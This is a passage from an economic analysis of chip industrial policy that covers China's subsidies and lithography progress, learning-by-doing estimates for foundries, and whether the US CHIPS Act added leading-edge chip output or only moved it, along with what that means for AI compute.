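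In a later work, *Divide and Conquer*, Minnich (2026) argues that governments also gain leverage when an industry has many competitors of unequal strength, because the weaker ones will trade technology for access to a new market. This may help explain China's difficulty with EUV lithography, where ASML has no weaker rival for China to approach.

### The Big Fund

China's home market for chips grew quickly in the 2010s, which improved the country's bargaining position. In 2014 the government set up the Big Fund to buy stakes in chip companies.

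The fund's first phase raised about 139 billion yuan and went mainly to manufacturers such as SMIC. A second phase of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and put more into equipment and materials. The third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together, much of it from large state banks. Roughly two-thirds or more of the provinces also adopted chip policies under each national five-year plan that Goldberg and colleagues studied.

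Chinese companies also tried to buy foreign technology. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, one of the most heavily supported companies, tried to buy Micron, and in 2016 another Chinese investor tried to buy Aixtron, a German equipment maker. Both attempts failed, and the US government discouraged or blocked many similar deals. Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its debts in 2020.

### Where China stands in late 2026

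SMIC's best process now matches the density of TSMC's 6 nm process, according to Ahmad and Wagner's (2026) teardown of a Huawei phone chip. Tom's Hardware reports that it packs transistors 38 percent less densely than Intel's latest process, 18A. SMIC calls it N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm technology. Because SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, it prints the finest layers in several passes with deep ultraviolet light. This makes production more complicated and harder to control, and the chips are less efficient.

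The table compares when each company first shipped chips at a similar level. It does not cover cost or volume, where SMIC is probably further behind.

| Technology | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–22 | 3–4 years |
| Density of TSMC's 6 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

Chinese companies can design AI chips faster than SMIC can make them. Fifteen of them are competing for its limited 7 nm capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Huawei, the leading designer, expects its Ascend 960DT processor to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

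Memory has been another obstacle. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type of HBM that SK Hynix put into mass production in 2024. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes this as a possible way around a key limit on Chinese AI processors. But Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that only 20–30 percent of CXMT's output works.

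China is furthest behind in lithography. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered China's first five immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. Chipmakers were starting to test them in their fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). These machines can print 28 nm features in one pass and could reach 7 nm in several passes. China plans to make five a year, compared with 130 from ASML, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

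The delivery surprised investors, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 percent in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines still being tested make a date before 2035 more plausible, though they do not disprove the forecast.

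EUV is much further off. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source and is three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. If output rises in proportion to power, 15 watts would print seven or eight. The light source is also only one part of the machine. In Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, one analyst puts China's EUV work at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004. ASML took another 15 years to get from there to products on sale. China could be quicker, since its engineers know that the method works and can study how ASML did it.

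### Subsidies and export controls

China's results since 2019 reflect both its subsidies and other governments' efforts to hold it back. The United States began by restricting chip sales to Huawei and a few other companies, but this had little effect at first because fabs in Taiwan and South Korea made many of the chips. The US government then barred foreign fabs from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, which affected nearly every advanced fab because they depend on American equipment. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China as a whole. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls on equipment in 2023. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

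Huawei's phone processors show the effect of the export controls most clearly. In 2020 Huawei launched a phone with a 5 nm processor made by TSMC, at almost the same time as Apple did. The controls then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Its next high-end processor, made by SMIC and released in 2023, used a 7 nm process, and its 2025 processor was still in the 7 nm class. Chinese subsidies grew over this period, so they cannot explain the setback.

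The controls also helped Chinese manufacturers by removing foreign competitors from their home market. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the following quarter, China provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's sales (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Because its customers have few alternatives, SMIC can pay for more of its own expansion.

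World demand also affects chipmakers' revenue. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times as high as a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company credited both new capacity and higher prices during a memory shortage that began in 2025. The growth of SMIC and CXMT therefore does not measure what the subsidies achieved.

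The years before the controls are a better guide to what subsidies achieved, because SMIC could still buy most of the machines it wanted. It reached both 28 nm and 14 nm about four years after TSMC, so the gap did not narrow during the Big Fund's first five years. The fund may have kept the gap from widening, since several companies without such support stopped developing more advanced processes.

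After the controls, SMIC kept advancing with a method that would make little commercial sense for a company able to buy EUV machines. Subsidies and guaranteed customers probably both made this possible, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed. The government increased its support partly in response to the controls, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate even with a detailed comparison of spending and results over time.

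### Does every latecomer need foreign technology?

Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They argue that access to this technology was as important as state support, and that China's lack of access helps explain why it has struggled despite having policies similar to its neighbours'.

Even in the United States, the government did much to spread technology. The military bought 72 percent of the country's integrated circuits in 1965 and required its suppliers to share what they knew. Strict competition policy also made it easier for other companies to get licences. Japan took advantage of this from the 1950s. MITI decided which Japanese firms could license foreign technology, guaranteed their payments, and in 40 percent of cases forced changes to the agreement in the Japanese side's favour.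 South Korea and Taiwan later obtained American technology in their own ways.

The finding is convincing as history, but it does not prove that a country could never manage alone. The phrase "substantial foreign technology" is broad enough to fit almost any country that enters an established industry. Nearly all the latecomers looked for foreign help, so there are few countries to compare them with. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were also close to the United States politically and sold heavily to American customers, which could account for part of their success. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a 2025 lecture on the same research by Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, puts the point more cautiously, as a hypothesis that industrial policy works only when it comes with access to frontier technology.

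The kind of access latecomers had to foreign technology seems to matter. The Soviet Union built a large chip industry by copying Western designs and remained years behind. RCA trained Taiwan's engineers in its factories, where they learned things they could not have learned by taking a finished chip apart.

China has reached the frontier in at least one part of the industry, although Goldberg and colleagues write that it has not done so in any. In 2022 YMTC, a state-backed Chinese maker of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, was the first company to sell chips with more than 200 layers of memory cells. It used foreign machines, and the United States restricted its access to them soon afterwards. This fits the view that subsidies can take a country to the frontier if it can buy the best equipment. China is now trying to make that equipment itself. If its lithography machines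 succeed in volume production, they will be the strongest evidence so far that a latecomer can reach the frontier with much less foreign help.

### A country's own AI and the world frontier

Taiwan's support for TSMC has helped AI development more in other countries than in Taiwan. The companies that train the most capable models are mostly American, and they can buy Nvidia chips made by TSMC or design their own for TSMC to make. Improvements in TSMC's technology therefore reach these companies within a year or two.

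Subsidies have a different effect in China because export controls stop Chinese developers from buying the best foreign chips. Each additional chip from SMIC can add to what they have, whether or not the same chip could have been made in Taiwan. A Chinese fab could therefore add a lot to China's compute even if it added little to the world's.

Suppose the leading American developer has 100 units of compute and the leading Chinese developer has 20. If a subsidy raises the Chinese figure to 25, the Chinese developer can train a given model sooner. But the American developer still has four times as much compute, so the date of the world's most advanced model hardly changes. The subsidy could affect that date indirectly if Chinese researchers used the extra compute to find better methods and published them, or if American companies invested more because they felt China was catching up. The Big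 Fund should still count for much more in a forecast of when Chinese developers will reach a given level of AI than in a forecast of when any developer will.

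## Do subsidised factories make chips cheaper worldwide?

Most of the money in the US CHIPS Act is for factories rather than research. Factories can help AI developers by making more chips, and possibly by making each chip cheaper. A chipmaker's costs tend to fall as its total past output grows, which economists call learning by doing. If subsidised factories add to that output, and companies in other countries learn from it too, chips could become cheaper worldwide.

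### How experience lowers costs

When a new chip first goes into production, as much as 90 percent of output may be faulty, but with experience the failure rate can fall below 10 percent (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*). Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips. If ten of them work, each good chip costs $1,000, but if 90 work, each costs about $111. Engineers improve the process by studying the faults in each batch and adjusting the machines, so they need to make wafers to learn.

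Learning can multiply the effect of a subsidy. If a foundry receives a $100 subsidy for each wafer and cuts its price, it sells more wafers and gains experience sooner. That experience makes later wafers cheaper to produce, so the foundry can cut its price again without further help. *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, by Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues, finds this multiplier in foundry prices, although international competition for buyers such as Nvidia weakens it.

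Economists have measured the multiplier more fully for electric-car batteries. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimate that battery makers' costs fall by 9.2 percent each time their experience doubles. In their simulations, subsidies alone raise world electric-car sales by 29.9 percent, and subsidies and learning together raise them by 170 percent, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Learning would have produced some of that 170 percent without any subsidy, so the multiplier is smaller than the two figures suggest.

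Chipmakers also have their own reasons to gain production experience. Before he led TSMC, Morris Chang had Texas Instruments cut its chip prices every quarter, even when the market did not require it, to win orders and lower its costs through experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries would typically have charged 9.1 percent more if they had ignored the future value of experience.

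Learning by doing is not in itself a reason to subsidise a company that already takes full account of what it will learn. The case for a subsidy is stronger when other companies also learn from its production, because a foundry has no reason to make extra wafers just to lower its rivals' costs.

### A model of foundry costs

Goldberg and colleagues set out to measure who learns from whom. In the February 2026 version of their model, a foundry's cost of making one more wafer is:

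cost = other factors × H^γ

The other factors include wages and the complexity of the chip. H is the foundry's experience with a particular technology, meaning a combination of process node and wafer size:

H = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × foreign output of this technology

All three outputs are cumulative. If γ is negative, costs fall as experience grows. The other two parameters set how much one kind of experience counts relative to another. If μ is 0.1, for example, ten wafers made abroad add as much to a foundry's experience as one of its own.

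The data come from the same price survey as their subsidy estimates, which has 17,089 quarterly responses from fabless companies between 2004 and 2019. Each response gives the price and size of an order, technical details of the wafers and the country of the foundry. Taiwan supplied 56 percent of the wafers, China 10 percent, Singapore 8 percent and the United States 7 percent. The survey does not name the foundries, so the model treats each country as a single supplier, in effect TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for China.

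The researchers worked out costs from these prices, allowing for profit margins that shrink as more foundries enter the market and for foundries that charge less at first to gain experience.

### What late entrants' prices show

The evidence for learning across borders comes from foundries that adopted a technology late. At the 90 nm node, Taiwanese and Japanese foundries began with high prices, which fell quickly. Chinese foundries entered later at much lower prices, which fell slowly. The same pattern appeared in every follower country for chips between 50 and 89 nm.

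China's flat prices make sense if Chinese foundries began with knowledge from abroad. If foundries learned only from their own output, the flat prices would suggest that experience hardly matters. Suppose a leader has 10 units of experience and makes 100 more. By the model's main estimate, its costs fall by 58 percent. A follower that starts with 138 units' worth of foreign experience and also makes 100 units cuts its costs by only 18 percent, because foreign experience has already given it most of the savings.

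The estimated learning rate, the fall in cost each time experience doubles, therefore rises as the model allows more kinds of learning. The table also gives the estimates that Goldberg and colleagues presented in October 2025, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| What a foundry can learn from | February 2026 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5% (3.6–5.4%) | 10% (8–11%) |
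| Also its own output of other technologies | 12.4% (6.3–18.1%) | 12% (8–15%) |
| Also foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% (16.4–27.9%) | 44% (21–60%) |

In the full February model, γ is −0.36, α is 0.18 and μ is 0.14. The learning rate follows directly from γ, here with one more decimal place:

learning rate = 1 − 2^γ = 1 − 2^(−0.364) = 0.223, or 22.3 percent

A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made by a foreign foundry. But foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers as it has, so it can learn more from their total output than from its own.

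The main estimate halved in four months, although both versions use the same survey and years. The estimate of μ rose from 0.05 to 0.14, and the estimate of how readily buyers switch between foundries more than doubled. In the February version, changing the assumed form of competition only moves the learning rate between 22.1 and 22.9 percent. Other modelling choices evidently matter much more, so the true uncertainty is wider than the February interval.

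Low prices at entry could also be due to the followers' governments subsidising production most heavily at the start. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, though it would have to have happened in every follower country. Lower quality is a less likely explanation, at least for China. Between 2005 and 2008, yields were above 75 percent for all the Chinese orders in the survey and for 89 percent of the Taiwanese orders, partly because China was making older kinds of chip.

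The effect of other foundries' output is harder to separate from the effect of time. The model controls for cost changes that affect every technology in the same quarter, but not for improvements specific to one node. For example, when an equipment maker improves a machine used mainly at 65 nm, a foundry that starts late gets the better machine even if earlier foundries made no more wafers than planned.

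The researchers accept that their measure of spillovers may include better equipment and technology transfer. They suspect that much of the learning spreads through shared suppliers and customers. TSMC may solve a problem with ASML, for instance, and ASML can then use the solution with other foundries. Extra production would speed up some of this learning, but some would happen anyway, so the estimate of μ probably overstates what a subsidy would achieve.

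### Earlier evidence from memory chips

Irwin and Klenow studied 32 companies that made DRAM chips between 1974 and 1992, across seven generations, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They also had to infer costs from prices, but they knew how much each company shipped. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience, close to the new estimate for other chips.

Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about three times as much from its own output as from the same amount of another company's. It learned just as much from foreign companies as from those at home, so a country that subsidises its own chipmakers partly provides what they call an "international public good". They found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others, although many people believed this in the 1980s.

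The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for individual chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady change in costs over time, the estimated rate was 1.3 percent for 1-megabit chips and 31.5 percent for 4-megabit chips, but the average was still 18 percent. Even in the older data, then, it was hard to separate the effect of learning from the effect of time.

The two studies disagree more about whether experience carries over to other products. In the DRAM data, experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived, since each generation lasted only three to five years. For foundries, by contrast, making a wafer with another technology adds about a fifth as much useful experience as making one with the same technology. TSMC's managers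 have told investors they expected experience at 10 nm to help greatly at 7 nm. But *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of DRAM makers, finds smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products. It also finds that companies learn most at the start of a product's life.

### What extra output is worth

Suppose a foundry has 100 units of experience and a subsidy leads it to make 10 more units than it otherwise would. Its new cost, as a share of the old one, is:

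(110 ÷ 100)^(−0.364) = 0.966

The subsidised foundry's costs fall by 3.4 percent. A foreign rival that also has 100 units of experience gains about 1.4 units (0.138 × 10), so its costs fall by only 0.5 percent. With the October estimates, the subsidised foundry's costs would fall by 7.6 percent and its rival's by 0.4 percent. The rival benefits little under either set of estimates.

Learning across borders helps followers more than the leader, TSMC. If all of a newcomer's experience comes from abroad, a 10 percent rise in foreign output increases that experience by 10 percent, and its costs fall by the full 3.4 percent. Learning across borders therefore has limited value for AI in the near term, because TSMC already makes most of the leading AI processors.

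Even the larger saving is modest. When new process nodes arrived every two years, they cut the cost per transistor by about 29 percent a year. At that pace, costs would fall by 3.4 percent in about five weeks. AI developers would save a smaller percentage than the foundry, because the price of an AI chip includes memory, packaging and the designer's profit.

The benefits are larger if the same company owns the subsidised fab and the leading ones. The model would count a TSMC fab in the United States as a separate American supplier, but TSMC can move engineers and methods between its plants. Irwin and Klenow cite IBM engineers who said in 1982 that yield improvements at one plant quickly spread to the others, including those across the Atlantic. Another researcher thought this knowledge could be only partly transferred, because yields often depended on conditions at a particular plant.

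### When does a subsidy race raise world output?

In a subsidy race, several governments pay chipmakers at the same time to build in their countries. Goldberg and colleagues describe two ways this could increase world output. The first is learning across borders, which lets each country's subsidy lower costs in the others. The second is competition. A foundry's costs fall fastest as it gains its first experience, so subsidies can help several newcomers become serious rivals to the leader, which may then have to accept lower profit margins.

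By the February estimates, costs fall by 22 percent each time experience doubles, whether from 10 units to 20 or from 100 to 200. But a newcomer with 20 units still has costs about 80 percent higher than an otherwise similar leader with 100. Governments would have to support the newcomer for a long time before it could put much pressure on the leader's prices.

The result also depends on how much of the subsidised output replaces wafers that the leader would have made:

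change in the leader's experience = 0.138 × subsidised output − output the leader loses

Suppose a subsidised foreign rival makes 20 units, which causes the leader to make 5 fewer. The leader gains 2.8 units of experience from the rival but loses 5 of its own, so its costs are higher than they would have been. By this estimate, the leader's costs fall only if its output drops by less than about 14 percent of what the rival makes. The threshold is 5 percent with the October estimate of μ, and about a third with Irwin and Klenow's estimate for memory chips.

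The leader could easily lose more than that, because buyers are very sensitive to price. According to the model, if one foundry cuts its price by 1 percent, its orders rise by about 18 percent relative to those of other foundries offering the same technology. If all of them cut their prices by 1 percent, orders for that technology rise by about 7 percent relative to other technologies. But the model does not estimate how much total orders would grow if every kind of chip became cheaper, which matters most for world supply. During a shortage, a new fab is less likely to take customers from the leader, though it may still discourage the leader from building more capacity.

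A subsidy race can also move production to more expensive places. If a fifth of the world's output moved to sites where each wafer costs 30 percent more, the average cost would rise by 6 percent. To offset this through learning alone, foundries would need about 17 percent more production experience than they would otherwise have. Moving output without increasing it would not provide that extra experience.

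Conditions on subsidies make such moves more likely. For electric cars, Head, Mayer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* that rules requiring local content quadruple the growth in North American battery-cell factories that subsidies bring. But the rules also raise costs and lead fewer buyers to claim the subsidy, which undoes more than half of the increase in electric-car use. An earlier version of the battery study by Kwon, Barwick and colleagues (2024) found that different countries' subsidies reinforced one another, except where China required carmakers to use Chinese batteries.

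Shipbuilding is a less hopeful comparison. *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy* (Balsinde, 2025) summarises a talk in which Pinelopi Goldberg said that China's shipbuilding subsidies mainly took business from Japan and South Korea, although they also lowered freight rates by 6 percent. Goldberg expects subsidies to bring more shared benefits in newer industries, including chips, because companies in them still have more to learn.

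*Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026) simulates the long-run effects of the subsidies that governments introduced between 2015 and 2023. In the simulation, China's electronics exports rose by about 20 percent, while EU and US electronics exports fell by up to 7 percent. Average real wages rose across the world, but this gain was worth less than the subsidies cost.

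This is only indirect evidence about chips. The simulation groups them with phones and computers in one electronics industry, and it leaves out tax credits and cheap loans. It also assumes that an industry's productivity in each country depends on its size there, so companies that lose business become less efficient instead of learning from the winner. Even if the result is right, a subsidy race that wastes public money could still lead to more chips and bring advanced AI slightly sooner.

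No one has yet used the foundry estimates to settle the question. In October 2025 Goldberg and colleagues suggested that subsidies in different countries might reinforce one another, but that spillovers might also lead governments to subsidise too much. In February 2026 they were still simulating a "subsidy game" between two countries and had no results to report.

### How well do the estimates fit AI chips?

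The foundry data end in 2019, the year the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale, so they contain almost nothing about how foundries make today's AI processors. Learning could be faster with EUV, because the process is harder and leaves more to improve, or slower, because only a few companies have experience to share. The data also leave out memory chips. Irwin and Klenow's DRAM estimates may be some guide to HBM, but they are more than 30 years old, and HBM makers also have to stack the chips and connect them.

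Since 2019, export controls on China may also have made it harder for knowledge to cross borders. Goldberg and colleagues stress that spillovers depend on companies being willing and able to share what they know. If they stop sharing, a subsidised foundry keeps more of the benefit, and foreign chip designers gain only if they can buy from it.

The model also leaves out construction grants and research subsidies. A construction grant adds to the world's learning only if it increases total global capacity. Research subsidies could lower costs by more if they made a new process node arrive sooner.

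Learning by doing mainly makes existing nodes cheaper. A foundry would need 6.7 times as much experience to halve its costs this way. A new node can bring much of that saving at once. It can also reduce the electricity each calculation uses, whereas a higher yield on the old node does not.

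## Have the chips acts of the 2020s added leading-edge production or moved it?

A subsidised fab adds to the world's chipmaking experience only if it makes wafers that nobody would otherwise have made. Fabs in the United States now make chips at or near the leading edge, including some AI chips. But TSMC, the most important chipmaker for AI, is also building quickly in Taiwan, and it made most of its promises to invest in the US after securing its US grant. The CHIPS Act probably influenced where TSMC put several fabs but added only slightly to world output.

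### What the US grants paid for

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 fab projects, according to the Congressional Research Service. More than four-fifths of the grant money went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements but still had no final award in June 2026.

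The programme started slowly. Congress passed the law in August 2022, and the department announced its first final award in September 2024. The last milestone that triggers a payment is due in October 2033.

Waiting for a grant may have delayed some fabs. TSMC planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026, but in January 2024 it postponed the opening by at least a year, partly because it did not know how much support it would get. Samsung put off full production in Texas from 2024 to 2025 while pressing the government to pay sooner. Local media reported that GlobalFoundries held back its construction plans in New York until Congress acted. A company that would have built without a subsidy has a reason to wait if starting early might weaken its case for one.

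Other delays had little to do with the grants. TSMC could not find enough people in Arizona experienced in installing chipmaking equipment, and local unions opposed its plan to bring workers from Taiwan until the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023. Micron moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030, a delay county officials attributed to shortages of labour and supplies. Intel delayed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 because of weak demand, and said in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

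### How close are the new fabs to the frontier?

The table shows the main US fabs for leading-edge processors. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service, company announcements, Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall* (a 2026 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston) and 张's *台积电法说会* (a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 call with investors).

| Fab | Process | Earlier planned start | Actual or latest planned start | Company's first use of the process |
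|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | 2024 | Late 2024 | 2022, in Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | Late 2022, in Taiwan |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A, roughly 2 nm | 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2025, in Arizona |
| Intel Ohio | Not settled | 2026 | 2030 | – |
| Samsung Texas | 2 nm, originally 4 nm | 2024 | 2026, under its 2024 award | Late 2025, in South Korea |

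TSMC's first Arizona fab opened about two years after its process entered production in Taiwan, and the second will open nearly five years after its process did. By then, TSMC will have been making 2 nm chips in Taiwan for almost two years. Some of this lag may be deliberate, since Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that overseas fabs should stay two generations behind those at home.

The lag matters less for AI because phone makers usually buy the newest process first, and designers of large AI chips tend to follow a node later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process, and TSMC began making them in Arizona in October 2025. Their successors, Rubin, use 3 nm, which TSMC plans for its second fab there.

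Much of the first fab's output goes into other products. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple's Tim Cook said at a ceremony on 4 December 2026 that the number of Apple chips made there would pass 100 million by the end of the year. If each chip is the size of a phone processor, one wafer yields about 500, so 100 million would take 200,000 wafers, or about 17,000 a month if TSMC made them all in one year. The same wafers could hold about 12 million large AI dies, before subtracting faulty ones. Making Apple's chips in Arizona can still help AI developers, but only if TSMC uses the capacity this frees in Taiwan for AI chips.

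Intel's Fab 52 is the only one of these fabs that began with its owner's newest process. It makes mostly Intel's own processors for personal computers and servers. In September 2025 Intel agreed to make general-purpose processors that run alongside the AI chips in Nvidia's systems. Samsung's Texas fab has a more direct link to AI. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make Tesla's next AI chip there, after Samsung had spent years looking for a large customer for the site.

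### What did the government get for its stake in Intel?

When the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in August 2025, it agreed to release $5.7 billion from the company's factory award without waiting for Intel to finish the promised work. Another $3.2 billion remained tied to a programme to make secure military chips. Releasing the $5.7 billion early makes extra production less likely, because Intel can now keep that money even if it never completes the Ohio fab.

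The deal may have done more to keep Intel in chip manufacturing. If Intel's share of its own foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's chief financial officer said this option was meant to discourage a sale of the business. A month before the deal, Intel had warned that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if no major outside customer wanted it.

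Intel would still have needed customers to fill a larger factory. If the government's support keeps Intel competitive, AI chip designers could eventually have a third leading-edge supplier, alongside TSMC and Samsung. That could increase output in the 2030s or push TSMC to charge less. But Intel was already falling behind when the government chose to support it, and there is little evidence so far that large AI chip designers will move their main products to it.

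### How much more does an Arizona chip cost?

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in America vary widely. The US industry association put it at 30 percent, while TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, suggested about 50 percent in 2022, based on the company's experience at an older plant in Washington state. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more. Su's figure is the increase in what a customer pays, so it leaves out any extra cost that TSMC absorbs.

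TSMC's accounts show that it absorbs some of the extra cost of producing overseas. In the second quarter of 2025, a drag of slightly more than one percentage point on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, came mainly from the Arizona fab, according to TSMC (2025). Exchange rates caused a larger loss, but cost savings and busier factories offset most of both, so the margin fell by only 0.2 points overall. The company expects its new overseas fabs to lower the margin by nearly two points in 2026, as 张 reports, and by three to four points over the next few years. These figures include fabs outside the United States.

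TSMC's revenue will be about $176 billion in 2026 if it grows by 44 percent, as the company forecasts. At that revenue, a two-point reduction in margin would cost $3.5 billion a year, and a reduction of three to four points would cost $5.3–7.0 billion. TSMC could soon lose about as much each year as its entire US grant.

The cost gap at the new fabs must currently be much larger than AMD's figure. TSMC does not publish the fabs' share of its sales, but suppose it is 5 percent. Making the same chips in Taiwan would cost about 32 percent of the revenue from them, or 1.6 percent of the company's total revenue. Adding the two-point loss raises that cost to 3.6 percent, more than twice as much. Much of the difference is probably temporary, because TSMC has to pay for a new fab's machines before the fab makes many wafers. TSMC expects costs to fall as the Arizona site grows, but its forecast implies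 that the added costs of opening more American fabs will exceed those savings for several years.

Grants and tax credits reduce the cost a company records for buildings and machines, so these margin losses probably already reflect them. If so, TSMC earns a lower margin in Arizona than in Taiwan even after subsidies lower its costs there.

### Why did TSMC keep promising more?

TSMC's plans for the United States have grown 22-fold since 2020, while its grant has not changed since 2024.

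| Date | Total US plan | Grant as a share of the plan | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12bn | – | Talks with federal officials; no chips act yet |
| December 2022 | $40bn | – | CHIPS Act in force; no award yet |
| April 2024 | $65bn | 10% | Preliminary award of $6.6bn |
| March 2025 | $165bn | 4% | Tariff threats and rising AI demand |
| July 2026 | $265bn | 2.5% | US–Taiwan trade deal, larger tax credit and further growth in AI demand |

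President Trump put TSMC's total planned investment in Arizona at $365 billion on 4 December 2026, after the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced $100 billion at the ceremony for the fifth Arizona fab. TSMC then said that Wei had already mentioned this money in July and that its official plan was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

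Three-quarters of the $265 billion came after the grant was final, so the grant probably doesn't explain that part. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a grant of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate than the larger shares in some contracts. TSMC and Micron both got below that level by promising to spend more. Those promises lower the grant's share of planned spending, but they don't affect chip supply until the companies build something. In July 2026 TSMC told investors that the timing of the latest $100 billion would depend on the market and customer demand, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

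The tax credit is a stronger incentive because it grows with the investment. The $265 billion plan covers 12 plants, an average of $22 billion each. At the 35 percent rate, a plant of that size could receive up to $7.7 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before the credit's end-of-2026 deadline for starting construction. The tax rules require substantial physical work or a minimum amount of spending by then, so a ceremony alone does not qualify. Still, the timing suggests that the credit may have affected when TSMC started, even if it would have built the fab eventually.

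Tariffs gave TSMC another reason to build in America. Trump argued in March 2025 that the threat of tariffs worked better than grants. Under the trade deal of January 2026, a Taiwanese company building a US fab can import chips equal to 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying certain tariffs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the deal for TSMC's July announcement, though the department had an obvious interest in claiming the credit. Even if the department is right, tariffs raise the price of imported chips for American buyers, so they encourage companies to move production to America but give them little reason to make more chips worldwide.

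TSMC mostly attributes its faster expansion in Arizona to customer demand. In January 2026 it moved its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). A company negotiating over tariffs also has reasons to flatter its American customers, but TSMC's worldwide spending supports its explanation. In July, it raised its worldwide investment budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and, according to Focus Taiwan, attributed the increase to lasting demand, including from AI agents. The increase for 2026 alone was about $8 billion, more than the entire US grant.

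TSMC has also looked outside Arizona, telling investors in October that it was assessing sites in Texas and discussing a possible partnership with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. A Texas site would be very unlikely to start in time for the current tax credit. TSMC may be counting on an extension, but its interest suggests that demand would now bring it to the United States with less public money than in 2020.

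### Did Arizona take fabs from Taiwan?

TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six overseas, counting both leading-edge fabs and advanced packaging. It used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached its target, but it has dropped that practice for 3 nm and is adding fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan at the same time. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, due to start in the first half of 2028. If Arizona were simply replacing Taiwanese fabs, TSMC would have little reason to expand in both places so quickly.

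But Taiwan might have received even more fabs without the American ones. Whether Arizona adds to TSMC's total depends mainly on what limits the company's production. TSMC said in October that chipmaking equipment was in short supply, and it is converting some of its 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips. If machines are the main limit, each one installed in Arizona is one fewer for Taiwan. The American fab then adds nothing to world output, and may reduce it while its new staff learn to use the equipment.

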